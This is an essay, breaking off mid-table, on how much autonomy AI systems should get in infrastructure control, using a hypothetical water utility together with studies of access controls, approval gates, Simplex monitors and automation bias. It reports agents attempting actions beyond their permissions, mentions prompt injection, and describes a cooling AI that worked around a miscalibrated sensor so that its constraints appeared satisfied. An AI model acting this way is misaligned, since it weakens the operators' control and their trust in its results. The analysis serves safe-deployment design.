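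A utility can respect both arguments by deciding in advance which emergency actions the AI system may take alone. Engineers would list the valves it may close without an answer from the operator, leave out those that supply hospitals, and require two independent signs of a burst, such as falling pressure and rising flow. Every other action would still need approval. The AI system could then act quickly in situations that engineers have thought through, without general permission to improvise.

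### How many clean actions justify promotion?

Operators will want to let an AI system take more actions alone as its record grows. The rule of thumb applied earlier to outages puts the 95% upper bound on the error rate at about $3/n$ after $n$ independent, error-free actions. In the valve example, a \$300 review costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below 300 ÷ (200,000 × 0.6), or 0.25%. To show that the rate is that low, the utility would need 3 ÷ 0.0025, or 1,200, error-free closures. That would take four months at ten closures a night but 23 years at one a week, so operators cannot realistically use this method to justify ending review of rare actions.

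Many proposed rules require much less. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* notes that after ten clean approvals, the error rate could still be as high as 25.9%. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that include AI, recommends at least three, five and eight work cycles before successive promotions, along with a low error rate and no critical errors. After eight error-free cycles with one checked action each, the error rate could still be as high as 31%. With 100 checked actions per cycle, that upper bound would fall below 0.4%. The number of checked actions therefore matters more than the number of cycles.

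A test can continue after an error, but it then needs more trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing learned controllers, calculates that showing an error rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. This approach is impractical for very low error rates. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that showing a rate of one failure in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure. A utility that needs that level of assurance for its interlock has to get it from a simple, separate design that engineers can analyse.

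An inattentive approver can also make an AI system's record look clean. Suppose the true error rate is 1%, four times the break-even rate, and the utility learns only of errors that the approver catches. An approver who catches 60% of errors has less than a 0.1% chance of recording none in 1,200 actions, while one who catches 10% has about a 30% chance. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, recommend planting occasional errors to check that reviewers are still paying attention.

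The framework promotes an AI system one skill at a time, and only when a person authorises it. The skill's correction rate must be low, and lower than it was three review periods earlier. Taken literally, this second condition would hold back a skill that had never needed a correction. The paper's small pilot measured the quality of an AI system's answers, so it does not show whether the promotion rule works.

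Demotion should be easier than promotion. Weber and Taneja make it automatic when quality falls, and *HAIF* lets any team member trigger it without formal approval. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for AI in network operations, treats a pattern of human overrides as grounds for review and possible demotion. At a utility, demotion during a difficult night shift could send dozens of extra approval requests to one tired operator. Returning the pumps to their conventional level switches would spare the operator that work.

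### Why a new model starts again

The record of 1,200 clean actions applies only to the system that performed them. A newer model may be better on average and still fail where the old one succeeded. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined upgrades of language models that judge whether documents answer a query. After one upgrade, the newer model got 2.3% of the judgments wrong that the older one had got right. After another, the figure was 11.5% under one set of instructions. Judging documents is very different from running pumps, but even the smaller figure is about nine times the 0.25% break-even rate.

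The change may also happen without notice. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that an effect measured in May 2026 had disappeared in June, although the protocol and model name were the same. The paper infers from eight runs in each month that the model was updated without an announcement. In a small manual test of coding models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that a database function passed every test one day and failed one the next.

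*Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for overseeing AI agents, suspends an agent when its provider releases a new version, until the agent passes validation again. It allows no waiver in the two highest-risk tiers. Shajari would also reassess an agent's authority after a change in its instructions, tools or surroundings. For a utility, such changes could include a new pump or the first winter after a summer trial.

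If every model update fully reset the trial, a provider that updates every three months would keep a four-month trial from ever finishing. The utility can instead ask for a fixed version, or replay recorded situations through the new one. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, measures the share of test cases in which an update changes the outcome, for example from escalating to acting. If the new version issued the same commands as the old one in 1,200 recorded situations, its error rate would be at most about 0.5%, with at least 90% confidence. That is the old version's limit of 0.25% plus another 0.25% for differences the replay could have missed.

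Exact agreement is hard for a language model to achieve. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that unchanged versions of two 2023 models gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. Engineers would have to examine each difference, and a model that varied this much would not inherit its predecessor's tier.

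### The cost of not acting

Excessive caution costs money too. Suppose the AI system makes ten pump changes a night, each worth \$100. Approving them all at \$15 each would cost about \$55,000 a year, and if a fifth of the changes expired before the operator answered, the utility would lose another \$73,000 a year. Requiring approval would then cost \$35 per change. If 0.5% of changes were wrong, each wrong change cost \$5,000 and the operator caught 60% of them, approval would save only \$15 per change. The AI system should make those pump changes alone. Podala Narasimha adds that frequent requests tire the people who answer them, so requiring approval for trivial changes may make them review important ones less carefully.

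Supporters of wider autonomy can also point out that human operators make mistakes. If night staff choose the wrong pump in 1% of cases and the AI system does so in 0.5%, insisting on the staff's choice doubles the errors. DeBardeleben accepts that many AI systems will outperform many people, but argues that operators know misconduct could end their careers, while an AI system has no such stake. The company remains liable, but liability mostly takes effect after the damage, which is a good reason to build limits into the controls beforehand. Neither point makes the AI system's pump choices worse, so for routine control, a measured error rate below that of the staff should count for more than the system's lack of a career to lose.

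## How is recommending kept apart from executing?

If a utility wants its AI system to propose valve closures but not carry them out, its engineers can write that rule into the system's instructions or give the system no working route to the valve. The two designs look the same in normal operation, because a system that has the password but follows its instructions also leaves the valve alone.

### Why an instruction is the weaker barrier

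An instruction not to write to the plant's systems protects the plant only when the model follows it. If an agent took 450 actions a day and broke that instruction in one of every 10,000, it would do so about once every three weeks. If the agent had no write access, the same attempt would produce an error message.

AI agents attempt actions outside their permissions often enough that operators should plan for it. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes the access controls on AI agents that help run Microsoft's cloud network. The agents regularly tried to use tools outside their assigned set because the language models had hallucinated abilities the agents did not have. The requests failed because the controls refuse anything the rules do not expressly allow. Such controls also limit the damage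 from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as an incident description. Even if the injected text overrides the agent's instructions, it cannot add permissions to the agent's credential.

A product labelled read-only may still hold a credential that allows changes, so the label needs checking. In 2025 Microsoft described a read-only mode for Azure SRE Agent, its agent for investigating faults in cloud systems. In a few cases the agent still received "contributor" access, solely so that it could read configuration data. An Azure contributor can normally change a resource as well as read it, so in those cases the agent's mode, rather than its credential, kept it from writing. An engineer can check whether a product's credential allows changes by logging in with it and trying to change a set point on a disconnected test pump.

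### The path of a proposal

Shortly before midnight, the imaginary utility's AI system calculates that lowering the pressure in zone 7 from 4.00 to 3.92 bar could reduce leakage. The system runs outside the control network and relies on copies of the readings, which a server inside the network sends out every minute. No computer outside can open a connection inward. CISA notes that companies typically use language models on their business networks, potentially with data exported from operational technology (OT). The strictest way to export such data is through a one-way gateway, whose hardware can send data in only one direction.

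The AI system reads the copies with a credential that can query the database but not alter it. Read access also needs limits because, as Malik and colleagues point out, an agent with an unrestricted function for querying devices could map an entire network. A map of a town's valves and pumping stations would be useful to an attacker.

The system writes its recommendation as a structured proposal with fixed fields. Ordinary advice, such as "consider easing the pressure in the western zones", leaves the details to whoever carries it out. A structured proposal specifies the function (change a pressure set point), the place (zone 7), the old and new values, the time of the readings behind it, the expected effect and when the proposal expires. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, which describes Microsoft's design for repairing network faults, the plan also includes conditions for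 success and for abandoning the attempt. Fixed fields allow a simple program to check the proposal, and they leave little room for an injected command.

Microsoft's checks begin with identity. Each request identifies the agent and the person it acts for, and the agent gets only the permissions that both have. An engineer with full control of the network therefore cannot pass on that control by starting an agent. In the Kiro case, by contrast, Amazon employees said that AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers who ran them.

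The request must then pass five layers of rules, any of which can block it. The table gives an example of each layer from Malik and colleagues and an equivalent for the water utility.

| Layer | Microsoft's example | At the water utility |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The requester must belong to a security group | The request must come from the registered scheduling system |
| Tool | The agent may use the network map but not the gateway to devices | The system may use pressure control but not chlorine dosing |
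| Function | It may read a device's details but not update its configuration | It may change a set point but not a PLC program |
| Parameter | The rule rejects any environment whose name begins with "prod" | Zone 7 must stay between 3.5 and 4.5 bar and move by at most 2% |
| Context | The agent may act only during an active incident, on at most 10 devices | The readings must be under five minutes old, with no repair under way in the zone |

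Microsoft's parameter rules match patterns of text, and Malik and colleagues concede that such patterns cannot express every constraint that depends on meaning. A pattern can confirm that 3.92 is a permitted number for zone 7, but the checker needs live readings and a model of the network to detect that a closed main has already weakened the supply to that zone.

If the proposal passes, the executor sends one command to the zone's PLC. The executor's credential should cover only the set points on its list, so that someone who takes over the executor cannot rewrite the PLC's program. The executor should also read the pressure directly from the plant, because the pressure may have changed since the AI system saw it, or the system may have misread it. For a higher-tier action, such as closing a valve between zones, the executor would wait for the operator to accept the values and then send exactly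 those.

Before running the command, the software described in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* locks the device so that two repairs cannot collide, saves the device's configuration, and checks that enough spare equipment is running to cover its loss. Afterwards, it monitors the device for a set period and restores the saved configuration if the repair has not worked.

When an operator types in the new set point, the utility can keep its one-way gateway. An automatic executor is less secure because it needs an inbound channel to receive proposals from outside. That channel should accept only completed forms.

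The last step is to log the proposal, the result of each check, the command and the pressure that followed. The AI system must not be able to edit this log. The log should also include refused proposals, because they are the best record of the harmful changes the checks stopped and the good ones they blocked by mistake.

### Microsoft's network agents

Malik and colleagues report that over eight months Microsoft ran more than 20 specialised agents in this way across hundreds of data centres. The agents worked with over 30 tools and services and 123 human users. They could diagnose faults but were not allowed write access to the core platform or to network devices.

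When an agent identifies a repair, it passes the job to one of more than 60 playbooks. A playbook is a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have written, reviewed and tested, and it may hold the narrow write permission that its repair needs. Configuration changes require temporary permission that lasts at most eight hours, and an agent can use it only through a playbook. The riskiest changes to production need approval from several people, and an agent cannot start that approval process.

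| Measure | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised writes | 0 in eight months |
| Detected attempts to gain higher permissions | 47, all blocked |
| Legitimate operations wrongly blocked | 0.3% |
| Agent operations per day | 450 |
| Playbook runs | 1,474 |
| Average time for a permission check | 3.2 milliseconds |

These controls appear to disrupt operations very little. If the 0.3% applies to all 450 daily operations, the system wrongly refused one or two a day, and nobody would notice a delay of three milliseconds. In the earlier calculation of when a limit is worthwhile, both the loss from delay and the share of good changes blocked would be close to zero. A human approver is much slower and may turn down more good proposals.

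Maintaining the rules takes more work. For the first three months, a central team controlled them and a typical change took 5.3 days. From the fourth month, each tool's team wrote its own rules in a version-controlled file, with a required review. The typical change then took 0.8 days, and conflicts between rules fell from 8.2 to 1.4 a month. Speed matters because engineers who wait a week for a missing permission have a reason to request far more than they need next time. But every tool team now needs enough security expertise to write correct rules, as Malik and colleagues acknowledge.

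Tying an agent to a person also causes a problem at night, because the agent works only while that person has an active session. If a utility's only operator logs out to inspect a pump, the utility loses its AI system until the operator logs back in. That may be acceptable for a system that only gives advice, but it would be a weakness in one the utility relies on to keep its tanks full.

### What zero unauthorised writes can show

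The agents had no permission to write to the core platform, so zero unauthorised writes there means that the permission checks blocked the agents' attempts. But a gap in the rules would let the same request through every time, rather than at random, and the 47 blocked attempts cover only the requests that the agents happened to make. The figure also leaves out any attempt that the system failed to detect.

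More importantly, a harmful change can be fully authorised. An agent that triggers a playbook cannot alter its steps, but it influences which playbook runs, when, and on which device. Restarting one of two routers that back each other up may do no harm, but restarting both cuts off everything behind them. The water utility could have the same problem if the AI system requested a faultless valve-closing playbook for both valves that supply a zone. The context layer therefore has to take into account what the executor has already done elsewhere.

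*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, which Malik and colleagues call a companion paper, comes closer to measuring outcomes. It reports that the system resolved more than 90% of well-understood faults without human intervention, that under 5% of repairs were unnecessary, and that none of the unnecessary repairs affected customers. If that rate applied to the 1,474 playbook runs, up to 73 of them could have been unnecessary, and none would have counted as an unauthorised write. Malik and colleagues also write that the agents resolved over 1,400 tasks. That number seems to come from the playbook runs, but a playbook can run without fixing the fault.

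Malik and colleagues describe agents as read-only, but the companion paper describes an "execution agent" that applies repairs itself, without prior approval at the higher levels of autonomy. Perhaps the execution agent works through playbooks, but neither paper explains this. Malik and colleagues' own access table also allows agents to write to telemetry (measurements from the network) and to software-development tools, subject to each tool's rules. Their abstract mentions thousands of operations a day, but the results give 450.

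Write access to telemetry would matter a great deal at a water utility because operators and the executor both rely on the readings. A system that could alter them could influence later decisions without controlling a pump.

All these figures come from the Microsoft engineers who built the system, and there is no comparison with agents that had wider permissions. They are good evidence that a company can enforce narrow permissions on AI agents with few drawbacks, but they don't show how many outages the arrangement prevented.

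### Google's estimate of preventable outages

Google's Zero Touch Prod project allows three ways of changing a live system. Automation can make the change, software can check it beforehand, or an engineer can use a "breakglass" mechanism, an emergency override that leaves a record. Engineers send risky commands through safe proxies, programs that review and run a command so that nobody has to log in to the machine. A safe proxy can also limit how quickly machines restart, much as a utility's executor could limit pump starts. Google estimates that these controls on human engineers could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages it evaluated.

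According to slides from a 2019 talk at USENIX, a computing association, Google's engineers estimated the 13% by deciding which kinds of outage counted, applying these criteria to a sample of post-mortems (written reviews of past outages) and extrapolating the result to all the post-mortems. The slides give the 13% as a share of "all outages in scope", which may be a narrower group than all the outages Google reviewed.

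The estimate is based on judgements made in hindsight, and "mitigated" could mean anything from a near miss to a slightly shorter outage. Nobody compared teams that had adopted the rule with teams that had not. Even so, a rule that helps with roughly one outage in eight is valuable to a large company, and according to the slides, the estimated savings were significantly higher than the cost of adopting it.

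The rule needs rewording before a utility applies it to AI. Zero Touch Prod treats automation as the safe alternative to a person typing commands. That is reasonable when the automation is a reviewed program that does the same thing every time, but an AI agent would also count as automation, even though it composes its commands as it runs. The reworded rule should require an agent's changes to pass the software check, as a person's would.

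### Review and autonomous modes

Azure SRE Agent can execute a much wider range of actions than Microsoft's network agents. According to Microsoft, it can run any action available through Azure's command-line interface, including creating resources and changing configurations. In review mode it investigates a fault, proposes an action and waits for approval, while in autonomous mode it acts without waiting. *Run Modes*, a demonstration site that restates Microsoft's documentation, lists review as the default and adds that only the agent's administrators can approve an action. Microsoft states that by default the agent never changes Azure resources without explicit human approval.

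Review mode is an approval gate, not a recommendation-only mode. If the agent's account already has write permission, only the agent's software makes it wait for approval. If the account lacks a permission, the agent asks to use a user's permissions temporarily. Customers can set a firmer limit through the cloud provider's identity system. According to Microsoft, that system determines what the agent can access, and the modes add further controls. For example, choosing "Write" for a connection to Google Cloud gives the agent no extra permissions there. If a customer grants only read permissions and prevents the agent from using a user's permissions, the system is recommendation-only whatever setting is selected in the menu.

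| Arrangement | Does the AI have write access? | What releases a change? | What can still go wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure SRE Agent, review mode | Often, or it can borrow a user's | An administrator's approval | The administrator accepts a harmful command |
| Azure SRE Agent, autonomous mode | Yes, within its permissions | The agent itself | The agent chooses a harmful command that its permissions allow |
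| Microsoft's network agents | Not to the core platform or devices | A playbook with its own permission | The agent requests a sound playbook at the wrong time or place |

Microsoft recommends review mode for production incidents and security alerts, and autonomous mode for routine reports, daily health checks and incidents in staging. It advises customers to start in review mode, watch the recommendations for two to four weeks, and then switch to autonomous mode for the triggers whose proposals they consistently approve.

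A few weeks is a short trial. An administrator who approved three proposals a day for four weeks would have checked 84. Even if all of them were correct, the error rate could be as high as 3 ÷ 84, or 3.6%, by the rule of thumb applied earlier.

Switching a trigger to autonomous mode can authorise several different responses. Microsoft explains that the same symptom might lead the agent to restart a program in one case and add computing capacity in another, depending on what it finds. An administrator who has approved twenty restarts and then switches that trigger to autonomous mode has also authorised responses that nobody has yet seen. Playbooks avoid this because the customer can authorise one repair and leave out the others. A utility would do better to grant autonomy for "start pump 3 when tank 2 is below half full" than for "respond to low tank levels".

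### Bounded execution

In bounded execution, the AI system sends commands without human approval, while fixed software keeps the plant within its operating limits. The utility's routine control tier works this way. The software can easily enforce limits on individual commands, for example by refusing a pressure below 3.5 bar or a step of more than 2%. Refusing a command is usually safer than adjusting it. If the AI system commands a faster pump and a wider valve opening, and the software reduces only the valve opening, the plant runs with an unplanned combination of settings.

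Limits on commands are not enough when the danger builds up gradually. The Simplex architecture, a design from research on control software, addresses this with two controllers. A complex controller, which may be an AI system, normally runs the plant. A monitor switches control to a simpler backup, which engineers understand thoroughly, when the plant gets too close to the edge of its safe operating envelope. Engineers don't have to prove that the AI system is safe, but they do have to show that the monitor will switch in time and that the backup can recover from whatever state the plant is in at that point.

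The timing of the switch is the hard part. Suppose a tank must never fall below 1 metre. The old level-switch rule can take over from the AI system and start every pump, but during the evening peak the town draws water faster than all the pumps can supply it. The monitor then has to switch at

$$L_{\text{switch}} = L_{\min} + r_1t_1 + r_2t_2,$$

where $r_1$ is how fast the level may fall before the pumps respond, $t_1$ is how long they take to respond, $r_2$ is how fast it falls with every pump running, and $t_2$ is how long the peak will continue. If the level drops 0.4 metres an hour for the first quarter of an hour and 0.2 metres an hour for the next three hours, the monitor must switch at 1.0 + 0.1 + 0.6, or 1.7 metres. At midnight, when the pumps can outpace demand, 1.1 metres would be enough. A monitor set to 1.1 metres all day would look sensible on the screen but would hand over the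 tank too late on a summer evening.

After a takeover, the monitor should not return control as soon as the level rises past 1.7 metres. Otherwise control could switch back and forth all night, with the pumps starting and stopping each time. The utility can set a higher level for returning control or require an operator to authorise the return.

Simplex also protects only against dangers that somebody thought to measure. An AI system could keep every level and pressure within its limits while leaving water in one tank for so long that the chlorine decays. If a faulty gauge shows a full tank, the AI system and the monitor will both rely on the wrong reading, but a separate safety system can still act because it has its own sensors. The safety system stops the dangerous equipment, whereas the simple controller keeps the water flowing, though less efficiently.

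### How Google's cooling moved from advice to control

Google's data centres went through these stages of authority over several years. Cooling equipment removes the heat from thousands of servers, and the best combination of pumps, fans and chillers changes with the weather and the load. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, supplied a system that recommended settings. Data centre managers decided whether to apply them, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

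According to Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, operators found that carrying out the system's recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether it could save as much energy without their having to do so. In response, Google let the system control the cooling directly in several data centres.

Every five minutes the new system, which runs in Google's cloud, collects readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It discards actions in which it has low confidence and checks the rest against constraints that the operators have set. The data centre's local control system then checks the chosen instructions against its own constraints before applying them. Operators can switch from AI control to the conventional rules at any time.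 Google also confined the system to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, giving up some energy savings for reliability.

DeepMind and Google later worked with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building controls, to try a similar system in other people's buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes three-month trials at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The paper calls the system's outputs recommendations, but the building's control system carried them out automatically once an operator had enabled AI control, so this was bounded execution.

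| Year | Arrangement | Reported saving in cooling energy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Staff apply recommendations | Up to 40% | Earlier energy use |
| 2018 | Direct control in several data centres | 12% at launch, about 30% after nine months | Historical baseline |
| 2022 | Direct control in two trials | 9% and 13% | Conventional control on alternate days |

The falling percentages do not show that direct control saves less than advice. Google gave the 40% as a maximum, and the World Economic Forum's *Google harnesses the power of AI to cut energy use* (2016) links it to one data centre. The 2022 trials used the most careful comparison: Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the AI system and Trane's rules, excluded the two hours after each handover, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Trane's rules had also been tuned beforehand,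 which made them harder to beat.

The system's current status at Google is unclear. The Star's *Can AI clean up one of the dirtiest corners of the corporate world?* (2022) reported that DeepMind had let its AI manage temperature controls in Google's data centres for several years. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes use across Google's global fleet but repeats the savings from 2016. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, its current data centre page, gives a ratio of total energy to computing energy of 1.09 for 2025 but doesn't mention AI control of cooling. That ratio is low, but many design choices contribute to it.

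Other reviewers are also cautious. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the 2022 trials as two field experiments rather than a lasting deployment. It does not count cooling in Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) without a public primary source, although Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to the one used there. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings from AI cooling are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site can achieve.

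For a utility, the trials are more useful for showing how hard it is to specify an operating envelope. Luo and colleagues ended up with 59 constraints on the system's actions and 24 on the resulting measurements, such as water temperature. The software could guarantee that every action met the action constraints, but it could only predict whether the measurements would stay within their limits. Measurements sometimes exceeded those limits under both the AI system and Trane's rules.

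The building managers had never had to state their constraints so exactly. Some limits conflicted with one another and left the AI system with no permitted action, while others blocked actions that were routine under Trane's rules. The engineers also found sensors that reported in different units from the limits. For example, a sensor reading of 12°C (about 54°F) would not trip an upper limit of 45°F, because the system would compare 12 with 45. Faulty limits can therefore stop good actions or let bad ones through, and a utility should test them on past data before any AI system depends on them.

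The AI system also learned to work around badly calibrated sensors. When the thermometer in a chiller read 2°F higher than the one in the main supply pipe, the system set the chiller to 47°F so that the main thermometer would show the permitted 45°F. This saved energy, provided the main thermometer was right. If it had been the faulty one, the building would have received water that was too warm while every constraint appeared satisfied.

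In Luo and colleagues' trials, conventional control was the default, and it resumed automatically if the AI system exceeded a constraint by more than a set tolerance or could find no permitted action. DeepMind's team or Trane could also switch the AI off if its choices worried them, and Trane then had to restore AI control by hand. This resembles Simplex, except that the automatic switch might not happen until a limit had already been broken. That delay is tolerable if a building gets slightly warm, but a pressure surge in a water main might do its damage before the switch happened.

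The AI system ran the two sites for only about three months in total, because it had control every other day of each trial. That is too short to reveal rare failures. But alternating also showed the engineers that the fallback still worked, since Trane's rules took over on the other days. A utility whose AI system had run the pumps for a year without interruption would have no such evidence about its old level switches.

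## Does a person who must approve catch the AI's mistakes?

When DeepMind's cooling system only gave advice, Google's data centre staff were the safeguard against bad settings. Every recommendation-only mode and approval gate relies on a person in the same way. If that person approves a harmful proposal, the plant is no better protected than if the AI system had sent the command itself.

Automation bias causes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. At the imaginary water utility, the operator might approve the AI system's proposal for a higher chlorine dose even though a hand-held test in the logbook shows a normal level. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, the operator might not notice that a tank is draining because he is used to waiting for the AI system's proposals, and it hasn't made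 one. An approval gate can't prevent this second kind of error, because there is no proposal to reject.

### Six wrong instructions and six missing ones

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes experiments, run with Kathleen Mosier and others, that measured both kinds of error. In the first experiment, 80 students flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and several gauges, and had to press a button in response to 100 events during the session. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

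Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same events. The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six, even though the correct information was on the same screen. Doubting the aid was evidently not enough to make them check it. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%.

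Overall, however, the aided students responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. The aid prevented many ordinary lapses and added a smaller number of errors on the events where it failed. Whether a utility should use such an aid depends on how much harm each kind of error does, since one wrong chlorine dose would do more harm than ten badly timed pump starts.

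The students were not professionals and had nothing at stake. They were also busy with the joystick, which probably made matters worse. Parasuraman and Manzey's research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concludes that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. Experts had this problem as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. A night operator who is on the phone about a burst main when a proposal arrives is in the same position.

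### When the machine chooses the action

The effect of automation also depends on which part of the work it takes over. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, who are critical of this line of research, Onnasch and colleagues (2014) used reasonable criteria to select 18 experiments for a meta-analysis of performance under lower and higher degrees of automation. More automation was correlated with better routine performance (0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1) but worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to do the task themselves (−0.34).

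Both correlations were stronger in experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action. They were 0.68 in routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown, although the second figure appears to rest on only two experiments. At the utility, the first kind of automation would show that pressure in zone 7 is falling faster than demand can explain, and the operator would have to think of a response. The second kind would propose opening valve 12, and the operator would only have to agree.

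The breakdown figures measure how well people take over a task, so they are only indirect evidence about how well people spot a bad proposal. Most of the participants were students, and an experiment with air traffic controllers found no significant effect. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces, because they think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree. Their objection is a good reason to test control-room staff directly, but not to assume that those staff would catch more errors than the students did.

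### How people approve AI agents

Most evidence about how people approve AI agents' actions comes from software development. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. About half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

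Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and testers refused only six that it would have allowed.

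Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was replacing the prompts with that classifier. The testers knew they were being evaluated and were working in a test environment rather than on their own code, so they may have cared less about damage. The company also gives no figure for harmless commands that the classifier blocked in the test. The 13.6% is still not reassuring, but a pump operator who has to live with the consequences might well do better.

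Developers describe similar habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Respondents who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than the rest. Heavy use might explain the link, since people who use agents all day see more incidents and more approval prompts. Either way, a utility shouldn't expect telling approvers about past accidents to make them careful.

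The information in the approval prompt makes a larger difference. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's requests. Each volunteer used one of four displays and made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copied the raw invoice rows into a file and then asked to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient were both permitted, so the request looked harmless to anyone who did not know where the file's contents had come from.

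| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact command | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The command, the user's original rule and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

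Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The last step, which only rearranged that information, had an estimated effect after adjustment of a 7.9 percentage point reduction, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it may have had no effect. Even with the best display, reviewers let through about one in four unsafe requests.

### Plans, steps and finished work

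Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, but only 3% of its permission requests. Some users must have rejected plans because of a change of mind or a matter of taste rather than an error, but the rejections suggest that people do read plans. Plans arrive less often than commands, and users can compare them with what they wanted. For the water utility, reviewing the night's pumping schedule once may be a better use of an operator's time than approving each pump start.

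A sound plan can still go wrong when the agent carries it out. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of people confirming multi-step work, found that the most frequent error was a mismatch between what the agent described and what it did. It also found that users overlooked the first mistake because the agent kept working and they expected it to correct itself.

Reading a record of an AI's steps afterwards is also unreliable. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology firm worked with an agent that uses a web browser. When the task was to calculate what a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart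 contained two.

An accurate log can also mislead people. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) examined how people check an agent's finished work. In one task, the agent read the existing reviews in a spreadsheet but did not use them to filter out old ones. Someone who saw the reading step in the log could easily assume that the agent had done the filtering too. Participants checked the output, the steps, or one against the other, and often combined these methods. Only comparing the steps with the result would reliably expose this kind of mistake.

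### What a 97% approval rate leaves open

Anthropic's 97% does not by itself show that people miss dangerous commands. With $p$ again the share of proposals that are wrong, $c$ the share of those that the reviewer catches and $f$ the share of good ones wrongly rejected, the rejection rate is

$$r = p\,c + (1-p)\,f.$$

A reviewer who rejects 3% of proposals could be perfect, if exactly 3% were wrong, or useless, if every rejected proposal was good. The approval rate sets an upper limit on the catch rate only when wrong proposals are more common than rejections. If 10% were wrong, the reviewer could have caught at most 30% of them (0.03 ÷ 0.10), and if 20% were wrong, at most 15%. Anthropic says most of the requests were probably safe. Its planted commands are much better evidence, because the testers' answers to them measure $c$ directly.

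A catch rate from one experiment may not hold where errors are rarer, as the following figures suggest.

| Experiment | How often the proposal was wrong | Share of wrong proposals that people caught |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Half of all requests | 45% to 76%, depending on the display |
| Skitka | 6 of 100 events | About 35% |
| Anthropic | One prompt in each session | 14% |

This comparison can't prove that rarity was the cause, because the tasks differed in too many other ways. But it is plausible that a person who has just seen several bad requests looks harder at the next one. At a utility where the AI system is usually right, the lower two rows are probably the better guide.

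### Five hundred proposals a day

Suppose the utility's AI system makes 500 proposals a day, 2% of them are wrong, and one operator reviews them all. If the operator catches 60% of the ten wrong proposals, four still go ahead. Reviewing all 500 at one minute each takes 8 hours and 20 minutes, which is more than a full shift and leaves no time to run the network.

The 60% is a high estimate for someone doing that job. If the operator performed like Anthropic's testers, catching 17% of the wrong proposals among the first 50 and 5% of those after that, more than nine of the ten wrong proposals would go ahead.

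The utility could instead let its fixed executor check the 400 most routine proposals against the operating envelope and send the other 100 to the operator. The table's figures apply if the sorting works fairly well and puts eight of the ten wrong proposals among those 100.

| Arrangement | Wrong proposals the operator sees | Caught | Wrong changes that go ahead | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
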